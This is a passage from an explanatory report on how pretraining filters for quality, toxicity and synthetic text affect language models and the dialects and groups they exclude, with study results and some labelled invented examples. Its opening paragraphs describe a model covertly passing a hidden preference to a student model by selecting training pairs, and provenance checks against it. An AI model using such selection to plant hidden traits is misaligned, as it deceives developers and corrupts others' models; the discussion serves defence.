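Suppose the model assigns A eight times the probability of B with the instruction and twice the probability of B without it. Then *w* is ln 8 − ln 2, or about 1.39. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference.

A record of who wrote each answer would not reveal the problem with such a dataset. The developer would also need to know which model selected the answers. The method shows that a model can bias a dataset through selection alone, but because it selects for a bias on purpose, it does not prove that ordinary reward-model filtering passes one on by accident.

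### What proof of authorship would cost

Given these experiments, developers have good reason to record which model wrote or selected each batch of data, especially if that model is related to the one being trained. This takes almost no effort for data generated in-house. But if outside contributors had to prove that they wrote their own answers, they might need to show an identity document, sign their files or let software record their typing, and AI-text detectors would wrongly accuse some of them. None of the studies above measures whom such a rule would exclude, but people without identity documents, a private computer or an institution to vouch for them would presumably struggle most to comply.

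The benefit of checking each person is also small. The replication used 10,000 lists from a single teacher, so someone who passes off a dozen chatbot answers as their own is very unlikely to plant a hidden trait, particularly if the chatbot is unrelated to the model in training. The risk is real when one anonymous supplier delivers thousands of answers, or when many contributors use the same chatbot without saying so and it shares a base model with the student. Strict proof is therefore worth demanding from a bulk supplier, but hard to justify for a Shetlander who offers twenty answers in dialect.

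## What the exclusions do to a model's behaviour and values

An audit can show that a filter removes most pages in a dialect, but not that a model trained on the remaining pages serves the dialect's speakers worse. The strongest evidence on that question comes from matched training, in which researchers train several models in the same way on text from the same source and change only the filter. Any consistent difference in behaviour then comes from the filter. These experiments are rare because each comparison requires pretraining another model, and most of them report only averages.

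### A trade-off in toxicity filtering

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For quality they used the classifier behind Google's PaLM model, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. For toxicity they used Perspective. They then fine-tuned every model on the same question-answering tasks and compared its scores with those of a model pretrained on all of C4, without the usual blocklist:

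| What the filter removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality pages, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest-quality pages, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest-quality pages | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic pages, mildest filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic pages, strictest filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |

Even the strictest quality filter raised scores slightly on average, though it lowered scores on questions drawn from books by 6.7%. The stricter toxicity filters lowered scores in most subjects. The team suggests that the loss of text may be the cause, but the strictest quality filter removed more text without lowering the average score.

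Toxicity filtering also made models less likely to write abuse but worse at recognising it. Removing the least toxic pages instead produced the models that recognised abuse best. Developers therefore need different training data for a polite chatbot than for an automatic moderator. Quality filtering made models better at recognising abuse but also more likely to write it.

### What a toxicity filter did to dialect

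Two years earlier, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured the effect on particular groups. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 for the same number of steps, after removing documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold kept 22% of documents. Without a prompt, the model trained on all of C4 had a 16% chance of writing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts, compared with 4% for the most heavily filtered model.

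But the filtered models predicted text less well. The strictest filter raised loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, about as much as cutting the model to a third of its size. The unfiltered model already had a perplexity of about 250 on tweets in African American Language (AAL) and about 120 on tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened this gap by raising loss more on the AAL tweets. Loss also rose more on sentences about female actors than on sentences about male actors. Among ethnic groups, it rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

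This is the most direct evidence that filtering pretraining text can make a model worse at handling a dialect. But few developers would discard 78% of their documents for toxicity, and the Apertus team removed only 5%. C4's blocklist had already removed every page containing a listed word, so the experiment doesn't measure any damage the blocklist did.

It is also hard to infer a model's behaviour from its loss. The loss per token on a passage of *n* tokens is −ln(*P*)/*n*, where *P* is the probability the model gives the passage. If a change makes a model 100 times less likely to write a 500-token passage about a female actor, the loss on that passage rises by only ln(100)/500, or about 0.009. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that a small gap in loss does not prove that a model is fair, although a large gap is a bad sign.

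The effects looked milder when people judged the output. On ordinary web prompts, raters found the filtered models' text about as grammatical and comprehensible as it was before filtering. Perspective scored the most filtered model's continuations of AAL tweets as more toxic than its continuations of other tweets, but human raters found the two similarly toxic.

### Steering a finished model is different

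*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports more severe damage, but from detoxifying a finished model, not from filtering pretraining data. The study used GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters, and tested four ways to make it less toxic: training it further on harmless comments, two methods of steering its choice of words, and generating ten answers and keeping the least toxic.

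One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With the other method, the ratio of perplexity on AAL tweets to perplexity on white-aligned tweets rose from about 3 to almost 400 at the strongest setting. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models strayed off topic more often when the prompt was in AAL.

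Xu and colleagues attribute this to the comments used to train the methods, in which AAL and mentions of minorities are too often labelled "toxic". A pretraining filter that learned from similar labels would make similar mistakes, but it might do less damage to the model, because filtering only gives the model fewer examples of a dialect to learn from, while steering pushes it away from the dialect every time it writes.

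### Toxic text can make a model easier to clean up

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried adding toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then made the models less toxic by various means. The table gives toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by loss on ordinary web text:

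| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 2.62 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 2.62 |
| Training on ranked pairs of answers | 38.9 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 3.23 |

Untreated, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on enough examples of abuse represents it as a distinct concept, which developers can suppress with little effect on anything else. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where weak steering reduced toxicity to 20.1 for the 4chan model and 24.8 for the other. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

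These results weaken the argument that developers must remove toxic text before training, which is also used to justify filters that mistakenly remove AAL and writing about sexuality. They do not show that a more lenient filter helps the people affected, because the extra text came from 4chan and Li and colleagues measured toxicity and general ability, not how well the models handled any dialect.

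### Recent experiments and their averages

Matched experiments since then have mostly confirmed that quality filters raise test scores, including outside English. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found this for Romanian, and *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) for French.

Results can depend on which tests researchers choose. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares random selection with DSIR, a method that picks pages whose wording resembles a target collection. At 1.34 billion parameters, the DSIR model scored 61.7% on seven tests, against 61.2% for the model trained on randomly chosen pages. On four other tests, the DSIR model scored 41.8% and the random-selection model scored 45.8%. The pattern was the same at 3.33 billion parameters.

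*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) questions whether large models need filters at all. The researchers trained models for many passes over a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, either raw or after one of five filters. The smallest models did better on filtered text. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw sample than on any filtered version, including the 2.1% that DCLM's filter kept. Adding pages with their words in random order eventually helped these models too. The researchers estimate that the same would hold for 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, but only with about 2,000 times the computing power of the largest current training runs, so developers still have a reason to filter for now.

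Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss on three English collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts. Their result therefore shows that training on rejected pages can help a large model predict English text that has mostly passed a filter. Training on these pages presumably also helps the model predict similar writing, but they published no test by dialect or community.

### Cultural knowledge in image models

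The clearest matched experiments on culture concern models that learn from pictures and captions. *No Filter* (2024) compares two models, each trained on a billion quality-filtered pairs. One set had only English captions, while the other drew on captions from around the world, translated into English:

| Test | English captions only | Captions from all languages |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects from many countries (Dollar Street) | 46.1% | 48.3% |
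| Landmarks around the world | 28.2% | 30.7% |
| Everyday categories (ImageNet) | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| Finding the caption for a photo (COCO) | 56.7% | 52.8% |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO, two standard tests, would keep the English filter, and the model would lose some ability to recognise homes and landmarks outside the English-speaking world.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained one model on 100 billion pairs of images and captions and another on ten passes through a random tenth of them, using the same total computing. When the models had to identify where household photographs came from, the first got 41.7% right and the second 35.9%. In a larger version of the model, the bigger collection reduced errors on ImageNet only from 25.6% to 24.9%. Repetition was a poor substitute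 for rare examples here, although Fang and colleagues found that repeating filtered text works well on ordinary benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also report that filtering by how well captions fit their pictures reduced cultural diversity, even at the largest scale.

These effects are small to moderate, and they may not carry over to text, because a language model can learn about a Nigerian kitchen from an English description even if the filter removed every page in Hausa.

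### Whose opinions finished models express

A second kind of evidence comes from testing finished models. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, a set of questions from American opinion surveys that researchers can use to compare a model's answers with those of social groups. The comparison can show that a model's views resemble those of one group more than another, but not why.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the cause in the training text. They used language models to classify samples from the corpora behind three open model families. The four pretraining corpora had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They then compared the corpora's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to 239 political statements.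 The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

That figure is less informative than it looks because the four corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their result does not establish a cause. They found that the corpora agreed on the direction of every issue despite different filtering, which suggests that the filters did not create the political skew. The skew could come from who writes on the web, or from what they write about. The study has no raw crawl for comparison, so it cannot rule out an effect that all the filters share.

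Fine-tuning changes the balance again. In the main pretraining corpus for the Olmo 3 model, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to one. In the fine-tuning data, the ratio was 6.3 to one among the example answers and 4.5 to one among the ranked pairs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which uses the OpinionQA questions, reports that fine-tuning can amplify imbalances of opinion in its data, and that some sequences of training make an existing preference hard to remove.

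Fine-tuning can also make a model lose the ability to express a view it learned in pretraining. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), whose subtitle refers to a "loss of in-context steerability", examines this by fine-tuning models towards one side of a value and then instructing them to take the other. If a chatbot cannot express a rural or religious view well, the pretraining filter may have removed that view from the training data, or fine-tuning may have suppressed it.

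The same uncertainty applies to dialect. Models score tweets lower when they are in AAL, but AAL was rare on the web before any filter ran, and the reward models used in fine-tuning also have dialect biases. Measurements of finished models are the best guide to what users will experience, but they can't show which stage of development caused a bias.

### From an audit to a claim about behaviour

Most of the evidence about lost voices comes from audits. Deas et al. and Stranisci et al. ran filters on text but did not train models on the results. At the shares of African American Language (AAL) that Deas et al. found, and assuming those documents are of average length, 100 billion tokens of training data would include about 30 million tokens of AAL if drawn from FineWeb and about 900,000 if drawn from FineWeb-Edu.

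The conclusion that the FineWeb-Edu model would serve AAL speakers worse depends on four assumptions. The first is that the missing documents are real AAL, though such labels are often wrong. The second is that other sources don't make up for the loss, though developers mix several corpora and another one may restore some of what the filter removed. The third is that the model learns noticeably less from 900,000 tokens than from 30 million. The fourth is that the difference affects something users care about, such as whether the model understands a question about a tenancy agreement.

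The difference must also survive fine-tuning, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of removing writing about AI from the pretraining data. In models that also received extra positive examples of AI behaviour, the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions largely disappeared after later training. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned each on examples from the same period as the test data. Models with out-of-date pretraining text still did worse after this fine-tuning.

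Finally, a filter that removes a dialect may improve the model in other ways, which would also benefit the dialect's speakers. That benefit could outweigh any harm from losing their own text.

### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test all this by starting from one pool of text, giving every model the same computing power, changing one filter, and scoring the results by group. They would need a third model, trained on filtered text with the group's rejected pages put back in place of other pages. In this invented example, the scores are the shares of correct answers:

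| Training text | Questions in the dialect | Questions in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60% | 70% |
| Filtered | 62% | 75% |
| Filtered, with dialect pages put back | 66% | 75% |

The filter improves results for dialect speakers by 2 points but widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 13. The third model shows that removing the dialect pages made results for dialect speakers 4 points worse. Without the third model, a developer could truthfully report that filtering had helped everyone.

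Speakers of the dialect should write the questions, and the researchers should test each model before and after identical fine-tuning. They should also train each version several times, since even identical training runs give slightly different results. A university or a small company could afford this. *Dango* (2026), for instance, compares Japanese models with 1.8 billion parameters that differ only in whether a filter had removed English from their training text. Welbl and colleagues came close to this design for toxicity, but without the third model or any fine-tuning. None of the published experiments described here includes such a test by dialect for the quality classifiers now in use.

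Researchers can use less compute by rerunning only a short stretch of training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, altered selected documents in the next batch of training text, and continued training. When they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, the models relied less on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Together with the experiment on synthetic biographies, this is good evidence that text about a group can change how a model treats that group. Researchers could use the same method to remove or restore pages in a dialect.

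### Could similar text replace what is lost?

Models learn from patterns spread over millions of pages, so if a filter removes one page that states a well-known fact, they can largely learn it from others. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents in which both halves of a fact appeared together, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of the facts but still far more than guessing would explain. When Longpre and colleagues removed academic sources from the Pile, scores on academic questions did not fall, presumably because the rest of the web contains much of the same information. Specialised knowledge was harder to replace. Scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8% without PubMed, an archive of medical research.

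The reply is much weaker for rare languages. English pages can teach a model about Māori customs, but they contain few Māori sentences. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either half of a fact, the models did not learn the fact, and something similar could happen to a language whose only newspaper is filtered out. A model might still learn the language's grammar from a Bible translation, but not how its speakers argue about football. Attitudes from larger languages may also fill the gap. Ceron and colleagues cite evidence that shifting a model's political views in one language also shifts them in others. A speaker of a small language could therefore get fluent answers with opinions learned mostly from English.

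The web has so many first-person accounts that losing any one of them hardly matters, but a filter that penalises "I" and "we" removes them as a group. Longpre and colleagues tested something close to this by removing the Pile's social sources, about 1% of its text. Scores on common-sense questions fell by 3.5%, while the overall average rose by 0.4%. The rest of the Pile still included plenty of informal web pages, so the result does not show what would happen if a filter removed nearly all of them.

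Such accounts may also teach things that a summary leaves out. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that six models given further training on people's reactions to events shifted 14 to 23 points towards the underlying beliefs on types of question the training had not covered. The shift remained when the researchers removed test situations that closely resembled the training ones. A model could learn what a storm at sea is like from novels and other sailors' blogs, so the Shetland fisherman's account is replaceable in that respect. But if his account also conveys his beliefs about luck, debt or the coastguard, a model is unlikely to learn them from a guidebook's description of the same storm.

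## Ways to filter that exclude fewer people

Most filters discard every page that scores below a single cut-off. A developer could instead keep every page, but Mohri and colleagues estimate that this would be worthwhile only with far more computing power than developers now use. They also used pages crawled before 2023, so their experiments don't show how a model performs when trained on a crawl in which about a quarter of the pages are synthetic. Several other methods fall between these two extremes.

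### Sampling instead of cutting

Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, varies how often its models see each kind of page. Its pipeline, described in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026), starts with 152 open datasets, which hold 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates cuts 2.13 trillion tokens, and removing documents that contain benchmark answers cuts another 14 billion. Software then sorts the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. The boundaries between bands differ for prose, code and mathematics.

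To decide how much to draw from each bucket, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixes. It then chose the final weights using a regression, a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the mix. If a bucket holds 100 billion tokens and the developer draws 20 billion at random, each page has about a one in five chance of being used. A cut-off might have excluded the whole bucket. Held argues for keeping weaker pages because much of what a model has to process in use will be messy too. The team changed the mix while pretraining Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, which finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens, according to Dial (2026) in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.

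In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method they developed for Olmo 3. For *m* groups of text, they train 3(*m* + 1) models with 30 million parameters each. They then look for the mix with the lowest predicted average error on 52 tests of mathematics, code and common sense, while limiting how often any text repeats. With 64 groups, this improved the results of one-billion-parameter models by about 12% over using each group in proportion to its size. By their rule, a developer who added ten dialects as separate groups would need only about 30 more small training runs.

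The choice of tests is a bigger obstacle than the cost. The weights must add up to 1, so text that improves no test takes space from text that does, and its best weight may be zero. Suppose that giving a dialect 1% of the mix raises the error on each of the 52 tests by 0.001 and lowers the error on questions in the dialect by 0.5. If no test covers the dialect, the average error rises by 0.001 and the formula rejects the change. If the developer adds a 53rd test for the dialect, the average falls by (0.5 − 52 × 0.001)/53, or about 0.008, and the formula accepts the change. Chen and colleagues count each programming language as a separate test, and a developer could do the same for dialects.

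Marin's buckets also don't separate pages by dialect, so the Shetland account would get the same weight as every other page in its topic and quality band. Most of Marin's text comes from a few datasets that organisations such as NVIDIA and Hugging Face had already prepared, and changing the sampling weights can't restore any page their filters removed.

None of these steps separates human from synthetic text. Marin deliberately includes some model output, such as records of AI agents at work. A fluent machine-written web page could also land in a high quality band and be repeated. Sampling can deal with contamination if an AI-text detector helps set the weights, as in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. Models trained with its method on equal amounts of human and synthetic text did better than models trained on the human text alone, though the tests used only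 two small models.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A developer who prefers a cut-off can set a different one for each group. In this invented example, a classifier scores 10,000 pages in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect. Half of each are worth keeping and half are junk, but the classifier marks the dialect down:

| Score | Standard, good | Standard, junk | Dialect, good | Dialect, junk |
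|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 1,900 | 400 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 800 | 1,000 | 170 | 100 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 250 | 1,500 | 130 | 140 |
| 0.0–0.2 | 50 | 2,000 | 50 | 240 |

A cut-off of 0.6 for everyone keeps 44% of the standard pages and 17% of the dialect pages, a relative retention of 0.39. To equalise retention, the developer lowers the dialect's cut-off until 44% of its pages pass too, which happens at 0.4:

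| | One cut-off | Equal retention |
|---|---|---|
| Good dialect pages kept | 150 | 320 |
| Junk dialect pages kept | 20 | 120 |
| Junk as a share of the dialect pages kept | 12% | 27% |
| Junk as a share of the whole corpus | 11.4% | 12.8% |

The lower cut-off lets in 170 more good pages and 100 more junk ones. Because the group is small, this only slightly raises the share of junk in the whole corpus, but over a quarter of the dialect pages in the training data are now junk. The filter also still keeps only 64% of good dialect pages, compared with 78% of good standard pages, because the classifier is worse at telling good from bad in the dialect, which would take a better classifier to fix.

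Equal retention also assumes that both groups have the same share of good pages. If most pages with a certain language label are really in another language, a lower threshold mainly lets in mislabeled pages. A lower threshold may also admit more synthetic text. In the audit by Deas and colleagues, readers thought much of the web text with features of African American Language (AAL) was machine-generated. If such imitations are closer to standard English than real AAL is, they will score higher and pass the filter first.

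Developers already set thresholds by language, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb2. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) shows that relative thresholds need not reduce quality. Its method kept documents that scored above the 60th percentile on each of several small classifiers. For Spanish, this retained over 9% more tokens than FineWeb2's rules and still led to better models. Raising the threshold to the 70th percentile improved the models further, so there is still a tradeoff between keeping more text and model quality.

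Van Oort and colleagues adjusted the filter thresholds for each dataset in their Dutch corpus, partly because a filter for Dutch can score a dialect as "less Dutch" and discard more of it. They scored a sample on its likeness to five languages and on 11 simple rules, then read examples close to the default cut-offs. This method takes staff time for every dataset, and readers who don't know the dialect may repeat the filter's mistake.

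The choice of groups affects who benefits. A single threshold for Scots might suit writers in Glasgow but remove most Shetland pages. A group with only 30 pages, however, is too small for a reliable threshold. The developer also needs to label every page by group. Guessing a writer's ethnicity, religion or sexuality from a web page is intrusive, and a file linking those guesses to web addresses would help anyone trying to find those people. Labelling a text's dialect is less intrusive, though dialect can reveal where a writer comes from. Setting a threshold for each dataset avoids guesses about individuals, but it helps only groups whose writing is concentrated in particular datasets.

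### Labelling pages instead of deleting them

Developers can also keep a page and label it with its source, a technique called metadata conditioning. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each website's name in front of its documents. The model receives the name but learns to predict only the text that follows. The final 10% of training uses pages without labels, since people rarely supply one when they use a model. Without this step, a model trained only on labelled pages averaged 50.3 on ten tests, against 55.7 for ordinary training.

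With the unlabelled final stage, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7, the same as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. An ordinary model trained on the best 70% of documents, as ranked by DCLM's classifier, scored 56.0, so labelling everything did slightly better than discarding more. But all of this text had already passed DCLM's strict filter, so the comparison doesn't show that labels could replace that filter, though they also helped on RefinedWeb and C4, which are less filtered. The team ran each experiment only once.

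Labelling pages with random strings worked as well as using real website names, so the benefit seems to come from marking which pages belong together. A developer could therefore use labels without revealing any site's address. Labelling only the most common sites and marking the rest "unknown" worked less well, which suggests that labels on small sites are useful too.

A second team got weaker results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and labelled 90% of the text. The table shows average scores on nine tests, without labels at test time:

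| Label during training | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Educational score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and educational score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Website name, following Gao and colleagues | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Only the web address helped, and only with long prompts. The team could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported, perhaps because the data, models and testing software differed. Educational scores did not help, but this is weak evidence against replacing a quality filter with a quality label. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5, so the experiment never tried the label on pages that the filter would reject.

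Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation for the difference between short and long prompts. They trained small models on artificial languages, with labels that showed which grammar had produced each text. Given the first five symbols of a text and no label, a model trained without labels completed 81% of texts grammatically, while one trained with full labels completed none. With 25 symbols, the figures were 82% and 83%. A model that usually gets a label can rely on it instead of inferring the source from the first few words. If real dialects behave the same way, someone who types a short question in Shetland dialect could get a worse answer from a model trained with labels.

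Labels seem to help a model keep regional differences apart. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on English-language news from four continents, with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named the country in a label. At three billion parameters, both models usually failed, but the one trained with labels did modestly better. It shifted towards the right local answer for both countries in a pair 24.1% of the time, against 21.4% for the model trained without them.

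The team also tested leaving one continent out of training. The models then predicted news from that continent less well, whatever labels they had. Labels therefore can't make up for text that a filter has removed. Mukherjee and colleagues also warn that careless use of labels could reinforce stereotypes about places. An answer that matches a country's newspapers may not suit the person who asked.

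Labelling has also been used for large models. The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) put the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training document. Such labels also let developers favour some sources after training. When Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's web address at the start of a prompt, their model wrote less toxic text. A company that always supplied that label might get a politer chatbot that seldom wrote like the fisherman, even if his account was in the training data.

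A web address doesn't show whether a person wrote the page, so source labels do little about synthetic contamination. Dates are more promising. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a model on text from separate periods, so later text cannot affect the earlier parts. It was designed to keep facts tied to their time, but it could also confine most chatbot prose to the parts trained on recent years. *ForTIFAI* (2025) keeps every document but, during training, ignores any token that the model already predicts with a probability above a set threshold, because models tend to assign high probabilities to their own output. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic text without getting worse. The method should spare unusual dialect words, which a model rarely predicts with high probability, but nobody has tested it on dialect.

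### Widening the examples of good writing

A quality classifier can also learn from a broader reference corpus. The developer adds letters, oral histories, forum posts and writing in dialect to the approved examples and retrains the classifier, which takes little computing. Finding the texts takes more effort, because someone who knows the community has to choose them and get permission to use them. Community-built collections can supply some, and institutions that can't share their texts could contribute to a common reference instead.

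Adding texts from more groups to a filter's approved examples should help those groups, because the audits show that filters favour pages resembling the approved ones. How much it would help, and how much it would lower test scores, is unknown. Language models wrote many of the approved examples for DCLM's classifier, so it may favour prose that sounds like a chatbot. A broader set of human-written examples would avoid this. It would not keep synthetic text out, but it could remove one reason the filter lets it in.

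### What an audit should report

Outsiders can judge any of these methods only if the developer publishes what went in and what came out. *DiaLLM* (2026), a project on dialects of English, reports how much of each national collection it kept: all of the Nigerian and British text, 41.5% of the Indian, 38.0% of the Canadian and 37.1% of the Hong Kong text. The losses don't follow national wealth. But *DiaLLM* gives the same general reasons for all the losses (formatting, transcription quality and completeness), so readers can't tell why the Hong Kong collection lost the largest share.

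Software can record the reasons as it goes. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CuratorKIT*, present a tool for fine-tuning data that logs every decision about every item and attaches a reason to each rejection. A developer who added group labels to such a log could publish a table like this invented one, for a dialect with 10,000 pages in the crawl:

| Stage | Dialect pages entering | Dialect pages removed | Standard English removed | Main reason | Worth keeping, of 100 removed dialect pages |
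|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) | 5% | Low confidence | 90 |
| Duplicate removal | 6,000 | 1,200 (20%) | 30% | Exact copy | 2 |
| Quality classifier | 4,800 | 3,600 (75%) | 60% | Low educational score | 50 |
| AI-text detector | 1,200 | 120 (10%) | 10% | Flagged as synthetic | 40 |

After the last stage, 10.8% of the dialect pages and 23.9% of the standard ones remain, a relative retention of 0.45. The last column comes from dialect speakers who read 100 of the removed pages at each stage. The quality classifier removes the largest share of pages, but the language identifier makes twice as many mistakes, about 3,600 against 1,800, so the developer should fix the identifier first.

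When a group's text is too rare to count in a crawl, a developer can run a test set of it through the filters, as Deas and colleagues did for AAL. They compared texts of similar length where possible, so that length would be less likely to explain a difference in scores. This audit doesn't remove synthetic text, but it can show where synthetic text collects if the developer also estimates the synthetic share of each group's text before and after filtering.

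Developers can safely publish counts by group for all but the smallest groups. Removed pages may contain private details or abuse, so a developer might show them only to reviewers from the group and publish a cleaned selection. Audits can also conflict with the right to withdraw. Marin publishes its list of sources and its code but leaves each dataset with its creators, so later runs of the pipeline won't include anything they delete. Held accepts that nobody can then reproduce the corpus exactly. Publishing the counts at the time of training would preserve the audit without keeping the withdrawn text.
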